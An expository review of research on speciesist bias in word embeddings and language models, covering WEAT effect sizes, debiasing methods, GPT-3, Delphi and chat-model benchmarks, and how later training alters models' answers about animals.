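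Writers choose what to mention according to their purpose. Jepson describes the linguist Goatly's study of BBC World Service broadcasts, in which the word that most often accompanied "bird" was "killed". For "horse" it was "racing", and the common companions of "mice" included "diabetic", "gene" and "liver". Journalists report deaths, races and medical experiments because these are news, so the pairing of "bird" with "killed" is not evidence that they dislike birds.

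A model can learn to associate "pig" with "slaughtered" from text that condemns slaughter as well as from text that is indifferent to it. Critics of farming probably write about slaughter more often than most people who eat meat. Takeshita and colleagues suggest training models on text by ethical vegans, which may contain less speciesist language. Such text might well increase the use of "who" for pigs, but it could also strengthen the association between "pig" and "slaughtered".

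Some evidence suggests that text broadly reflects attitudes. In the historical books, family members scored highest on concern and outsiders lowest, which matches what people say in surveys. But animals scored above marginalised people, which does not prove that writers cared more about animals than about those people. Leach and colleagues call the link between embeddings and reported beliefs over time "not strong", and add that nobody fully understands why it exists. Factory farming also arose in the twentieth century, so even if expressions of concern for animals did increase, people came to treat many animals worse.

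One way to separate attitudes from newsworthiness is to study text in which everyone answers the same questions. The Sealey and Pak collection includes 103 responses to questions about animals and humans from Mass Observation, a British project that asks volunteers to write about their lives and opinions. Researchers could ask a similar but much larger group to write about pigs and dogs, survey them about how much each animal matters, and check whether the associations in their writing predict their survey answers.

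## How the findings differ from those about human social groups

Researchers who measure bias against animals use methods that others developed for race and gender. The WEAT has covered both people and animals from the start. *Semantics derived automatically from language corpora contain human-like biases* (Caliskan, Bryson and Narayanan, 2017), which introduced the test, found that word vectors for names typical of Black Americans are closer to those for unpleasant words than names typical of white Americans are. It found the same pattern for insects compared with flowers. The paper called the racial bias problematic and the bias against insects "morally neutral".

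### Insects, names and careers

Caliskan and colleagues examined whether word vectors contain the associations that psychologists have found in people using the Implicit Association Test. In that test, people sort words by pressing one of two keys, and most are faster when flowers share a key with pleasant words than when insects do. The researchers reused the psychologists' word lists and ran the WEAT on GloVe vectors trained on 840 billion tokens of web text. In each row of the table, the first group is more strongly associated with the first set of attribute words.

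| Groups | Attribute words | Effect in people | Effect in word vectors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flowers, insects | pleasant, unpleasant | 1.35 | 1.50 |
| Musical instruments, weapons | pleasant, unpleasant | 1.66 | 1.53 |
| White American names, Black American names | pleasant, unpleasant | 1.17 | 1.41 |
| Young people's names, old people's names | pleasant, unpleasant | 1.42 | 1.21 |
| Men's names, women's names | career, family | 0.72 | 1.81 |
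| Mathematics, arts | male, female | 0.82 | 1.06 |
| Science, arts | male, female | 1.47 | 1.24 |

Caliskan and colleagues warn against comparing the two columns directly, because the effects in people come from reaction times and those in vectors come from words. Within the last column, the effect for insects is slightly larger than the effect for race, so the size of an effect cannot show whether a bias matters morally.

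For race, Caliskan and colleagues cite evidence from outside the word vectors: a field experiment in which researchers answered 1,300 job advertisements with nearly 5,000 résumés that were identical except for the names. Applicants with typically white names were 50 per cent more likely to be offered an interview. The names from that experiment gave WEAT effects of 1.50 and 1.28 with two different lists of pleasant and unpleasant words. The word-vector studies of farmed animals report no similar experiment showing that changing only a name changes how people behave.

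Comparing these effects with the ones for animals is tempting, but Leach and colleagues report Cohen's d, which is on a different scale from the WEAT effect size. For two groups of equal size, the conversion is

WEAT effect = d / √(1 + d²/4)

The race effect of 1.41 converts to about 2.0 on Leach's scale. In Leach's study, the gap in value was 0.75 between companion and farmed animals and 1.35 between humans and objects such as garbage. The race effect is probably larger than both because the two studies used different attribute words and different text, and because the three small collections in Leach's study gave noisier vectors. Effect sizes from the two fields therefore cannot show which prejudice is stronger.

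### Whether an accurate association can be a bias

Hagendorff and colleagues acknowledge that many countries have signed declarations affirming the rights of all humans, but that there is no such consensus about animals. A model that links pigs with bacon reflects what most people think and do. Hagendorff and colleagues conclude in their preprint that speciesist bias differs from racism and sexism "empirically (not normatively)". They mean that most people accept speciesist bias, but that it is still wrong.

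Majority opinion does not settle the moral question, since most people have accepted injustices before, but it does affect what a company can do about a bias. When a company removes racist output, it enforces a rule that most of its users share, whereas removing speciesist output takes a side in a dispute. National Review's *Peter Singer Decries AI “Speciesism”* (2025) shows how far apart the two sides are. It attacks Nautilus' *AI’s Innate Bias Against Animals*, which Singer co-wrote, and calls the argument behind "speciesism" misanthropic. It takes that argument to mean that herding cattle is as depraved as slavery. This does not follow, because two practices can rest on the same kind of mistake, such as ignoring an interest because of who has it, without being equally bad.

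Hagendorff and colleagues explain how an accurate pattern can still be a bias by distinguishing between "the world as it is" and "the world as it should be". A model can predict the world as it is, including its injustices. The researchers would rather models represent the world as it should be, without picking up racism, sexism or speciesism even from a society full of them.

For pictures, by contrast, Hagendorff and colleagues want the data to match reality, because scenes of pigs in meadows hide how most pigs live. Popular image collections mostly show pigs and hens outdoors, although most of these animals live in crowded factory farms. The researchers tested five image classifiers on 400 photographs, half of them from factory farms. All five recognised the animals less accurately in the factory-farm photographs, and for four of them the gap in accuracy ranged from 21 to 46 per cent.

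Arandjelović, in *Apropos of “Speciesist bias in AI”*, objected that by this reasoning, image collections of humans should include torture and self-harm. Hagendorff and colleagues replied that leaving out images of torture is unlikely to make people less interested in stopping it, whereas idealised pictures of farms keep consumers from learning the truth. So they judge a representation by its effect on how animals are treated, and value accuracy only when it improves that treatment.

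By Hagendorff's own standard, engineers should probably keep the association between "pig" and "slaughtered", because a language model without it would mislead people in the same way as a picture of a pig in a meadow. The objection that pigs are in fact slaughtered is therefore a good one for this association.

It is much weaker for other associations, as one of the group's tests of GPT-3 illustrates. The researchers described a dog and a pig playing in a meadow, then asked which animal is slaughtered, which should be confined and which looks ugly. GPT-3 chose the pig each time. "Slaughtered" is a reasonable guess, since anyone who had to bet would also choose the pig. But the answer about confinement is a recommendation and the answer about ugliness is a judgement of taste, and no farming statistic could make either of them correct. (After a differently worded story, GPT-3 answered that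 the dog should be confined.)

Research on gender offers a way to separate the accurate part of an association from the rest. Caliskan and colleagues found a correlation of 0.90 between how female 50 occupation words were in the vectors and the percentage of women in those jobs. They call such a bias "veridical", meaning that it matches the facts. Garg, Schiebinger and colleagues (2017), in *Word Embeddings Quantify 100 Years of Gender and Ethnic Stereotypes*, compared the facts with the stereotype. They scored each occupation word o by

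bias(o) = |o − m| − |o − f|

where m is the average vector of words for men and f the average for women, so a positive score means that the occupation lies closer to women. In vectors trained on Google News, the share of women in each job accounted for 46 per cent of the variation in these scores. Jobs with about equal numbers of men and women scored close to zero.

Garg and colleagues then added ratings from crowd workers, who judged how strongly people associate each job with men or women. The ratings alone accounted for 66 per cent of the variation, against 41 per cent for the real shares in the same set of jobs. When the researchers put both into one regression, the ratings still predicted the scores, but the real shares no longer did so significantly. The vectors followed the stereotype more closely than the workforce. (The workforce may still matter indirectly, because it helps to form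 the stereotype.)

A similar study of animals could use the share of each species that people kill for food and survey ratings of how much the animal matters to predict how close its name is to "ugly" or "slaughtered". If the ratings still predicted closeness after accounting for slaughter, the text would reflect more than the facts of farming.

Even an accurate association can cause mistakes about individual people. If nine in ten nurses are women, a translation program that writes "she" for every nurse is wrong about the rest. Associating farmed pigs with slaughter doesn't cause similar mistakes, because people slaughter nearly all of them. If something is wrong here, it is the slaughter, and a model could contribute to it only by making it seem normal. Hagendorff and colleagues compare their findings with face recognition that works less well for Black people, which needs fixing whatever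 the cause. That comparison fits the image classifiers, which also make mistakes, but not a word vector that correctly links pigs with slaughter.

### Swapping "he" and "she", or "pig" and "dog"

A standard remedy for gender bias is to copy each sentence in the training text, swap "he" with "she" and "man" with "woman", and train the model on both versions. "She is a doctor" then becomes as common as "he is a doctor". A few swaps produce nonsense, such as a man giving birth, but most produce sentences that could be true.

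Adding copies of sentences with "pig" and "dog" swapped often makes the training text less accurate. Suppose a text contains 100 sentences about pigs going to slaughter and 5 about dogs going to slaughter. Adding the swapped copies produces 105 of each, so the model learns from 21 times as many sentences about slaughtered dogs and slightly more about slaughtered pigs. The text now suggests that dogs are slaughtered as often as pigs, which is false in most English-speaking countries, and critics of speciesism are unlikely to consider this an improvement.

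Takeshita and colleagues consider swapping problematic for animals because, unlike with gender or race, nobody knows which attributes should correspond. In *Speciesism in Natural Language Processing Research*, Takeshita and Rzepka add that a fair model need not write the same things about humans and animals, since giving equal weight to their interests does not require it. Pigs, for example, have an interest in avoiding pain but none in voting. They would instead train models not to describe animals negatively or support speciesist practices. Someone would then have to decide which descriptions are negative and which practices are speciesist, a decision that swapping was meant to avoid.

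Methods that edit the vectors have the same problem. *Man is to Computer Programmer as Woman is to Homemaker?* (2016) proposed an early one. It finds the direction that separates "she" from "he" and similar pairs, written as a vector g of length 1, and removes that direction from words that should be neutral:

w′ = w − (w · g) g

If the gender direction g is (1, 0) and the vector for "nurse" is (0.6, 0.8), removing the gender component leaves (0, 0.8), which leans towards neither gender. Words such as "mother" keep their gender because it is part of their meaning. The direction from "pig" to "dog" would include barking and kennels as well as affection, so engineers would need a long list of words that should stay different. People would disagree about whether to include some words, such as "bacon", although most would agree on "bark".

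### Other remedies

Takeshita and colleagues discuss four possible causes of speciesist bias and suggest remedies for each. They did not test any of them in the 2022 study.

| Possible cause | Suggested remedy | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Labels in a dataset reflect speciesism | Give annotators non-speciesist guidelines | People disagree about what belongs in the guidelines |
| The training text is speciesist | Select text by ethical vegans | Such text may mention slaughter more often |
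| The model exaggerates small differences | Train on more varied text | The evidence for exaggeration is weak |
| The model learns unwanted associations | Use methods that need no list of biased words | The method may miss the bias or weaken harmless associations |

The researchers also describe the ideal training text, in which animals would have much weaker links to negative ideas than to positive ones. By contrast, the usual aim for gender is to treat two groups alike. A text that described pigs and people equally harshly would treat them alike but still fall short of the researchers' ideal.

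They mention two methods for reducing unwanted associations, Dropout and Self-debias. Dropout switches off randomly chosen parts of the network during training, so the model relies less on any single connection. It needs no word list, but it also contains no information about animals, so there is little reason to expect it to weaken the link between "pig" and "ugly" more than the link between "pig" and "mud".

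Self-debias works when the model predicts a word. The program places a description of the unwanted content before the sentence and checks which words become more probable. It then reduces those words in the original prediction:

new weight = p × exp(λ (p − q))

Here p is the word's original probability, q is its higher probability after the description, and λ sets the strength of the correction. Suppose "filthy" has a probability of 0.01 after "The pig is" and 0.03 when a description of contempt for animals comes first. With λ = 50, its weight falls to about 0.004. The method works only if the model connects the description with the right words. The model is more likely to do this for racism, which many texts discuss, than for speciesism, which few discuss.

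Takeshita and Rzepka later tested a simpler remedy, changing the question, on two OpenAI models from 2023. They gave the models 163 sentences that they considered speciesist and asked whether the action in each was morally wrong. They also asked this with an added instruction to consider anti-speciesism and veganism. With the instruction, GPT-4's "yes" answers rose from 1 to 101. GPT-3.5 answered "unknown" less often, but its "yes" answers rose only from 9 to 20, while its "no" answers rose from 115 to 134.

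GPT-4 could apparently apply an ethical view when the question named it. This helps a vegan who writes such an instruction, but it does not change the model's answers to anyone else. The test also did not try other instructions, such as one to consider farmers' interests, so it cannot show how easily the answers would have moved in the other direction.

### Annotators who see no bias

The commonsense section of ETHICS, a dataset of everyday moral judgements, has 21,795 sentences, and 864 of them mention an animal or a kind of meat. One of the two authors, who studies animal ethics, judged 163 of these speciesist. In one, the narrator eats chicken liver with beans and wine, which is labelled morally acceptable. Social Chemistry 101, a collection of 292,000 rules of thumb about behaviour, includes the rule that it is smart to keep chickens for food.

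Most annotators would accept these labels. Takeshita and Rzepka acknowledge that a dataset of commonsense morality is partly meant to record such opinions. They object that researchers also use these datasets to make AI safer, and that the labels then leave out animals and people who oppose speciesism.

Annotators disagree about sexism and racism too, but researchers can ask the people concerned. Some have used questionnaires to learn from LGBTQ+ people which stereotypes are false and harmful. Animals cannot answer questionnaires, and although welfare scientists can find out which perch a hen prefers by offering her a choice, they cannot use this method to learn which adjectives are biased against her.

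Takeshita and Rzepka suggest interviewing ethical vegans or employing them as annotators. Vegans may well notice contempt for animals that other people miss. However, they would be speaking for a group they do not belong to, and researchers would be choosing them for their opinions. The count of 163 has a related weakness, since it depends on one annotator who already opposes speciesism. A more convincing design would use annotators with different views about animals, report how often they agree, and show whether a model's bias score changes with the group that wrote the labels.

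### Harm that passes through people

A hiring program that rejects a woman because of her sex harms her directly, whereas a language model can harm a pig only through the people who read its output. Those readers would have to believe the output and then treat pigs worse or buy more pork. The effect can weaken at each step, although a widely used model could still have a large total effect.

Some writers give reasons to expect that readers will believe what a model writes about animals. Faunalytics' *Assessing Artificial Intelligence For Animal Welfare Biases* notes that language models sound confident and tend to confirm what users already think, which can make speciesist views seem authoritative. *Harm to Nonhuman Animals from AI* mentions that machine intelligence can seem more objective than human intelligence. These reasons make it plausible that readers will believe the model, but they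 do not show that readers change how they treat animals.

Takeshita and colleagues also claim that speciesist output harms vegans. They argue that if a program describes animals as food, vegans who oppose speciesism will take offence and stop using it, which excludes a minority from the technology. In their view, considering this exclusion unimportant would be discrimination against vegans. In the later paper, Takeshita and Rzepka add the example of a model that recommends dishes containing animal products to vegans.

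An advantage of this argument is that it concerns harm to people who use the programs, which researchers could measure with surveys or records of use. Neither paper offers such data, and the prediction that vegans will stop using the technology seems too strong, since they already use newspapers, shops and search engines that treat animals as food. The recommendation example also involves a different kind of fault. A program that suggests beef to someone who has said she is vegan has ignored her request, and it would make the same mistake with a nut allergy. Even proof of harm to vegans would not show that the program harms animals.

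### Animal names as insults

People also use animal names to insult one another, so a single word can express contempt for both a person and an animal. Takeshita and colleagues give the example of "bitch", which means a female dog and is also an insult to women. They leave such cases for later work. Dunayer, whose work on pronouns inspired their experiments, argues that calling a woman a dog insults both women and dogs.

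The overlap affects the tools for finding hate speech. HurtLex, a list of hate words by Bassignana, Basile and Patti, grew out of an Italian list by the linguist Tullio De Mauro and sorts words into 17 categories, including one for animals. According to the University of Turin, it now covers more than 50 languages. Takeshita and Rzepka found that other researchers had used HurtLex to count hurtful completions by BERT and GPT-2. A simple word list cannot be used to distinguish "cow" as an insult at the end of a sentence about a woman from "cow" as an animal at the end of a sentence about a farm.

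Removing every sentence with a HurtLex word from a training text would therefore also remove some ordinary writing about animals. If those sentences stayed in, the insults would still affect the vector for "pig". Researchers could separate the two uses by training one set of vectors on sentences about living animals and another on sentences that use animal names for people. Comparing the two sets would show how much of the pejorative association of "pig" comes from insults.

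Insults cannot explain the whole gap between farmed and companion animals, because "dog" and "bitch" are insults too, and dogs still score well. Words for human groups are also used as insults. Schoolchildren use "gay" as an insult, and "you throw like a girl" insults a boy by relying on a low opinion of girls. Takeshita and Rzepka similarly argue that animal names used as insults hurt people partly because the speaker assumes that animals are inferior.

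They also argue that reducing speciesist bias would benefit humans, since psychologists have found that people with speciesist attitudes also tend to have racist and sexist ones. The correlation is consistent with this, but it does not show that changing someone's view of pigs would change their view of other people.

### What language researchers have studied

In January 2024, Takeshita and Rzepka searched the ACL Anthology, the main archive of papers on language processing, for terms related to discrimination.

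| Search term | Results |
|---|---|
| racism | 2,380 |
| sexism | 1,690 |
| anthropocentrism | 11 |
| speciesism | 5 |

Five papers mention "speciesism", but none is about speciesist bias. One cites the Hokkaido group's 2022 study as related work, and another cites Hagendorff's. Most of the results for "anthropocentrism" are about human-centred features of language, and none concerns the moral ranking of humans and animals.

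The contrast is real, but the search somewhat overstates it. The survey counts two studies as the existing research on speciesist bias, and both appeared in journals outside the archive (*Information Processing & Management* and *AI and Ethics*). It does not count the study by Leach and colleagues, who are psychologists. The search could also miss papers that discuss the treatment of animals without using a philosopher's term for it. Searching for "animals" returned 6,720 results, which were too many to check.

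Takeshita and Rzepka also looked for animal names in 73,285 paper titles. They found 154, more than half of which were names of tools or datasets, and judged 22 harmful to animals, including "Lipstick on a Pig" and "Killing Four Birds with Two Stones". This is weak evidence about researchers' attitudes, since people use idioms without thinking about their literal meaning, and the 22 titles are 0.03 per cent of the total.

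Takeshita and Rzepka checked the tests in a large survey of bias research, including BOLD, BBQ, CrowS-Pairs and HolisticBias, and found no category for animals in any of them. The survey defines a social group as part of "the population" that shares an identity trait, and takes its examples from the groups that US anti-discrimination law protects. Animals do not fit that definition, so the omission may be deliberate. But HolisticBias and similar projects aim to cover bias broadly, and a model can pass all of these tests regardless of what it writes about animals.

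Work on AI ethics has a similar gap. In a study cited by Takeshita and Rzepka, Singer and Tse found 71 AI ethics courses with detailed materials. Only one touched on animals, in connection with wildlife conservation. Of 68 statements of AI principles, two referred to "sentient beings".

Researchers have since begun to develop separate tests for bias against animals. The Animal Harm Benchmark (2025) evaluates how language models portray animals and how their text might affect animal welfare. Faunalytics describes it as the first tool of its kind. Developers can now test for speciesist bias, but they have to choose to run the new benchmark, because BBQ and CrowS-Pairs still do not cover animals. Efforts to reduce the bias have progressed less than efforts to measure it. In late 2025, Nautilus still reported "no comparable efforts" to those against bias towards groups of humans.

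## Whether the associations predict what text-writing models say about animals

Most people now use language models that write whole answers. If the associations measured in 2022 carried over to these answers, the models would write about pigs as material and describe them more harshly than dogs. Models do write about pigs as material, but the tendency to describe them more harshly is much weaker, at least in models trained on human feedback. None of the studies about animals measured both associations and written answers in the same model, so any evidence of a link between them is indirect.

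### Association scores and biased behaviour

In *Intrinsic Bias Metrics Do Not Correlate with Application Bias* (2020), Goldfarb-Tarrant, Marchant and colleagues tested whether WEAT scores predict bias in programs that use word embeddings. They trained Word2Vec and fastText vectors and used them in programs that work out whom a pronoun refers to and programs that detect hate speech. They made the vectors more or less stereotyped, either by removing sentences from the training text or by moving the finished vectors. After each change, they measured the WEAT score and the program's errors again. If WEAT scores predicted the program's behaviour, the scores and errors should have risen and fallen together.

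They rarely did. In the pronoun task, the correlation was moderate for Word2Vec and absent for fastText. There was no overall relationship for English hate speech. The share of hateful tweets that the program caught correlated with the WEAT, but positively when the researchers had moved the vectors and negatively when they had edited the text. Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues still recommend the WEAT for studying bias in human writing, which is how Leach and colleagues used it, but not for measuring bias in a model.

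The two measurements often concerned different stereotypes, which may partly explain the poor match. One WEAT, for example, compared mathematics with the arts, while the pronoun task was about doctors and secretaries. Katô and Miyao repeated the experiment with word lists taken from the task data (*Analyzing Correlations Between Intrinsic and Extrinsic Bias Metrics of Static Word Embeddings*, 2024). The correlations were moderate to high for some measures of biased behaviour, but low or absent for others. *Choose Your Lenses* (2022) found a similar dependence on data in language models. An intrinsic score that had correlated strongly with biased behaviour accounted for only 2.5 per cent of the variation in that behaviour when the researchers calculated it from a different dataset.

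For animals, this suggests that an association is most likely to predict answers about the same topic. A link between "pig" and "slaughtered" might predict what a model writes about slaughter, but a low score on "precious" and "cherish" is much less useful for predicting how it will answer a question about housing a pig.

Studies of newer models disagree. According to *Let's Unlearn Stereotypes Before Decision-Making* (2025), some studies found weak links between a model's associations and its output when researchers trained the model further for a task, while others found stronger links when researchers only gave it instructions. *Bias after Prompting* (2025) attributes some of the disagreement to studies that used different metrics for bias in associations and bias in output. *Cross-Language Bias Examination in Large Language Models* (2025) cites work by Bai and colleagues in which a word-association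 test given as a prompt predicted models' decisions.

*Status Association Does Not Reliably Predict Decision Leakage* (Abdullah X, 2026) found no reliable link between models' associations about people and their decisions. Eight models guessed people's social status from Chilean surnames, then scored otherwise identical applications for jobs, fellowships, university places and legal aid. Gemini 3.6 Flash rated elite surnames 62 points out of 100 higher for status than common ones, but scored their applications almost the same. Across the eight models, the correlation between association and decision was 0.20 (p = 0.63). Eight models are too few to rule out a real relationship, but Gemini's results show that a strong association can have almost no effect on a decision.

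*Bias Audits Detect Bias but Disagree on Ranking* (2026) compared ten tests of model output on ten frontier models and found that the tests ranked the models differently. A model that does well on one test of bias against animals may therefore do badly on another.

### GPT-3 on what animals are "good for"

The closest comparison with the embeddings is the GPT-3 test by Hagendorff and colleagues, in which they asked the original "davinci" version what each of 12 kinds of animal was good for. This version had been trained to predict text, but not on human ratings of its answers.

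| Animal | GPT-3's answer |
|---|---|
| Pigs | pork, bacon, ham, sausages |
| Cows | milk, meat, leather, pulling |
| Chickens | eggs, meat, clucking, being eaten |
| Goats | cheese, milk, meat, being stubborn |
| Horses | racing, pulling, riding, meat |
| Dogs | companionship, hunting, herding, protection |
| Cats | sleeping, purring, being cute, being evil |
| Dolphins | swimming, jumping, saving people, being smart |

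These answers match the instrumental associations in BERT and RoBERTa, but the prompt made them more likely. It included four sample answers before each question, about parrots, donkeys, elephants and sheep. The answer for sheep was "cuteness, wool, bleating, meat", and the one for donkeys included "being stubborn" and "pulling". "Meat" then appeared in the model's answers for cows, chickens, goats and horses, "pulling" for cows and horses, and "being stubborn" for goats.

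GPT-3 cannot have copied its answer for pigs in this way, because none of the four words was in the samples. The sample for sheep may still have led it to list products for a farmed animal. GPT-3 was also asked for uses, and three of its four answers for dogs are jobs. Dogs survive the uses it listed for them, whereas pigs do not. The researchers set GPT-3 to give its most probable answer each time, so there is only one answer per animal and no way to tell how much the answers would vary.

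They also gave GPT-3 nine short descriptions of two kinds of animal, such as a cow standing next to a camel, and asked three questions about each. The descriptions did not contain the answers. The table counts the animals that GPT-3 named.

| Question | Farmed animal only | Other animal only | Both | "Unknown" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Which is slaughtered? | 7 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Which should be confined? | 7 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
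| Which looks ugly? | 4 | 0 | 0 | 5 |

The answers about use and treatment favour the other animals much more consistently than the answers about looks. GPT-3 called pigs ugly three times and a chicken once, but never a cow. So the pejorative association was less regular in generated text than the instrumental one, even before training on human ratings. Nine descriptions of three pairs of animals are too few to show how large the difference is.

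### Delphi on killing a cat and killing a pig

Hagendorff and colleagues found that Delphi, a program that answers moral questions, labelled killing a cat or dog as wrong and killing a pig, cow or chicken as okay. Killing a dog remained wrong "if it is culturally accepted", and killing a pig remained okay after "a miserable life in a factory farm". But Delphi labelled killing a pig "on the street" as cruel. A single vector for "pig" cannot alone produce both verdicts, since only the place differs.

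Delphi is also a poor test of whether associations carry over into answers, because its makers trained it on people's moral judgements. *Speciesism in Natural Language Processing Research* reports that Delphi classified 157 of the 163 ETHICS sentences that the researchers had judged speciesist as not morally wrong. ETHICS was among Delphi's training datasets, so these answers may repeat annotators' labels, regardless of the underlying model's associations.

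GPT-4, by contrast, condemned most of the same actions when the question mentioned anti-speciesism and veganism, and almost none when it did not. GPT-4's learned associations were the same in both conditions, so they cannot explain why its answers changed. The test did not compare farmed with companion animals.

### Farmed animals as food in chat models

In *Speciesism in AI*, Jotautaitė, Caviola and colleagues (2025) asked four chat models to continue phrases about killing, processing or eating an animal. For pigs, cows and chickens, the models continued approvingly or without objection 59 per cent of the time on average, although Gemini 1.5 Pro objected to 71 per cent of these prompts. For cats, dogs and dolphins, the models refused 95 per cent of the time.

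The researchers also found rationalisations of violence in 19.4 per cent of the answers about farmed animals and 0.6 per cent of those about the others. The second figure is low partly because a refusal is unlikely to contain a rationalisation. The comparison shows that users get very different answers about the two groups, but not how the models would describe eating a dog if they did not refuse.

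The 2022 pattern persists most clearly in how models treat killing. BERT linked pigs, cows and chickens with "slaughtered" but not dogs or cats, and the chat models treat the killing of the same farmed animals as an ordinary subject. Dolphins fit the pattern less well. In the seven sets of embeddings, appealing wild animals such as dolphins scored below farmed animals on concern, but the chat models refused almost as firmly for dolphins as for dogs. People in English-speaking countries seldom eat dolphins, so an animal's link with food predicts the refusals better than its concern score does.

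Jotautaitė and colleagues also used a language model to help write a benchmark of 1,003 statements they considered speciesist. In one, the speaker praises a soft leather jacket made of pig skin. Seventeen models classified an average of 86 per cent of the statements as speciesist, but judged only 34 per cent morally wrong. The benchmark has no harmless statements, so a program that called every sentence speciesist would score 100 per cent. The 86 per cent therefore only partly measures how well the models recognise speciesism.

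The differences between uses are more informative:

| Use of the animal | Share of statements judged wrong |
|---|---|
| Meat | 28% |
| Leather | 30% |
| Hunting | 38% |
| Fur | 49% |

The order broadly matches opinion in the West, where people accept meat more readily than fur. The order also limits what can be predicted from an animal's name. The models condemned 69 per cent of statements about rabbits, the highest share among the six most common species, and 27 per cent of those about sheep, the lowest. This difference could come from the animals themselves or from what people do to them, because the published results separate the statements by species and by use, but not by both together. The benchmark leaves out cats and dogs, so it cannot show whether the models would have judged the same use of a dog more harshly.

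### Minds, dislike and direct choices

Other associations carry over less well. Hagendorff's group concluded from GloVe that training text portrays animals as lacking minds. Jotautaitė and colleagues gave the four chat models 15 common claims about animals, including that fish don't feel pain, that animals don't dream and that pigs have less complex emotions than dogs. But the models objected 60 per cent of the time and discussed both sides 38 per cent of the time. Only GPT-3.5 endorsed any of the claims, about 5 per cent of the time.

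The models also showed little preference when asked whether to save a dog or a pig from a sinking boat. In earlier research, both adults and children clearly favoured the dog. The models would have too if they had chosen according to the value scores of Leach and colleagues. Their neutral answer may reflect training to avoid taking sides. It doesn't contradict the difference in the other test, because a model can decline to rank a dog above a pig and still help a user cook a pig.

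In direct choices, seven models did favour humans. They almost always chose to save one human over as many as 100 dogs or pigs, and did so more consistently than human adults. But when the question described a human and a chimpanzee as having equal mental capacities, all seven were neutral about which to save. Jotautaitė and colleagues tentatively suggest that the models give weight to mental capacity rather than to species. However, the question drew attention to mental capacity, and emphasising another trait might have had the same effect.

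### Tests of models from 2026

Most of the chat models in those experiments are now old. *Do LLMs Hold Their Values?* (Luong, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports that Kanepajs and colleagues combined 50 scenarios with 50 species in their 2025 benchmark, AnimalHarmBench, and found systematic differences between species. Every scenario had to fit every animal, so the benchmark could not include questions about milk or eggs. Sentient Futures' *AnimalHarmBench 2.0* widened the test to several aspects of moral reasoning about animals, and its developers renamed it ANIMA in May 2026.

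Luong and colleagues tested seven models, including Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, in conversations of five turns. The user first asks an everyday question, such as one about buying a collar that sprays citrus when a dog barks. In the second message, the user asks for the model's view on the animal's welfare, and in the next three argues against that view. The score, from 0 to 1, measures how well the model keeps to its view.

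| Group | Average score |
|---|---|
| Companion animals | 0.602 |
| Wild animals | 0.522 |
| Farmed animals | 0.462 |
| Invertebrates | 0.396 |

The order held in all seven models and matches the embeddings in placing companion animals above farmed ones. However, conversations about a dog's collar and a farm's costs differ in much more than species. When the researchers kept the scenario the same and changed only the animal, the average difference was 0.027, compared with 0.14 between companion and farmed animals overall. Most of the gap may therefore come from the situations in which people discuss each animal. The scores are also uncertain, because another language model assigned them and their correlation with expert ratings was only 0.47.

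A model's behaviour can vary even more between situations when it acts for a user. In *Your AI Travel Agent Would Book You a Bullfight*, Brazilek, Christoph and colleagues (2026) had ten models book tourist activities. Random choice would have avoided activities that exploit animals 65 per cent of the time. Claude Opus 4.8 avoided them 64.7 per cent of the time, and GPT-5.5 19 per cent. The researchers made the harmful activity the closest match for each request, so a low score can mean that the model followed the request, rather than gave animals little weight.

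In the test, the ten models avoided a dolphin swim in Hawaii 83 per cent of the time but a marine park in Orlando only 1 per cent. Both involve captive marine mammals, so associations with the animals' names could hardly predict both results. A better predictor was how much attention each activity's welfare problems receive in news reports, web searches and Wikipedia, which had a rank correlation of 0.58 with the models' choices, though across only 13 scenarios. This suggests that text influences models' choices through what people write about particular practices as well as through the words that surround an animal's name.

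### Why later training breaks the link

BERT and the embeddings learned only from text. A chat model first learns to predict text in a similar way, then learns from example answers, and often from human feedback as well. In the usual version of the last step, people compare answers, a second program learns to predict their ratings, and the developers adjust the model to write answers with higher predicted ratings without moving too far from its earlier behaviour. In the ideal case, the new probability of an answer y is

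P_new(y) ∝ P_old(y) × exp(r(y) / β)

where r(y) is the predicted rating and β sets how closely the model must stay to its old probabilities. The sign ∝ means "proportional to", because the probabilities must still add up to 1.

Suppose that, before training on ratings, a model refuses 10 per cent of requests for a recipe, whether the animal is a pig or a dog. Raters have no preference between helping and refusing when the animal is a pig, but they rate refusing 4 points higher than helping when it is a dog, and β is 1. After training, the model still refuses 10 per cent of requests about pigs, but it refuses about 86 per cent of requests about dogs. Training could equally remove a difference that the model had learned from text. The gap in the earlier associations therefore can't be inferred from the gap in the answers, or vice versa.

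Later training can make a large difference, as an experiment with a small open model shows. In *Helpfulness Hurts*, Seawell, Brazilek and Tidmarsh (2026) started with a version of Llama 3.1 that had received extra training on text expressing compassion for animals. This version scored 60.2 per cent on the English questions in ANIMA. After training on general examples of helpful answers, it scored 35.7 per cent. After training on programming examples instead, it scored 65.2 per cent, which was not significantly different from the starting score. All three versions had learned from the same earlier text. In a second pair of models, trained with automatic ratings of their answers, the one given helpfulness data also scored lower than the one given programming data, with 15.4 per cent against 30.3 per cent on the full set of questions.

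Some of the earlier text's effect remains, however. *Alignment midtraining for animals* (2026) compared two versions of a Llama model, one given extra training on documents about animal welfare and the other on documents about urban density. After both were then trained on 5,000 unrelated questions and answers, the first scored 55.7 per cent on ANIMA and the second 44.8 per cent. Changing what a model reads about animals can therefore change its answers, but neither experiment measured word associations, so they do not show whether the associations caused the change.

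Researchers could check whether the associations predict a model's answers by running two tests on an open model at each stage of its training. One would measure how strongly the model associates "pig" and "dog" with words such as "slaughtered" and "ugly", and the other would score its answers to matched questions about the two animals. If the gap in the answers changed between stages while the gap in the associations stayed the same, the associations could not explain the change.
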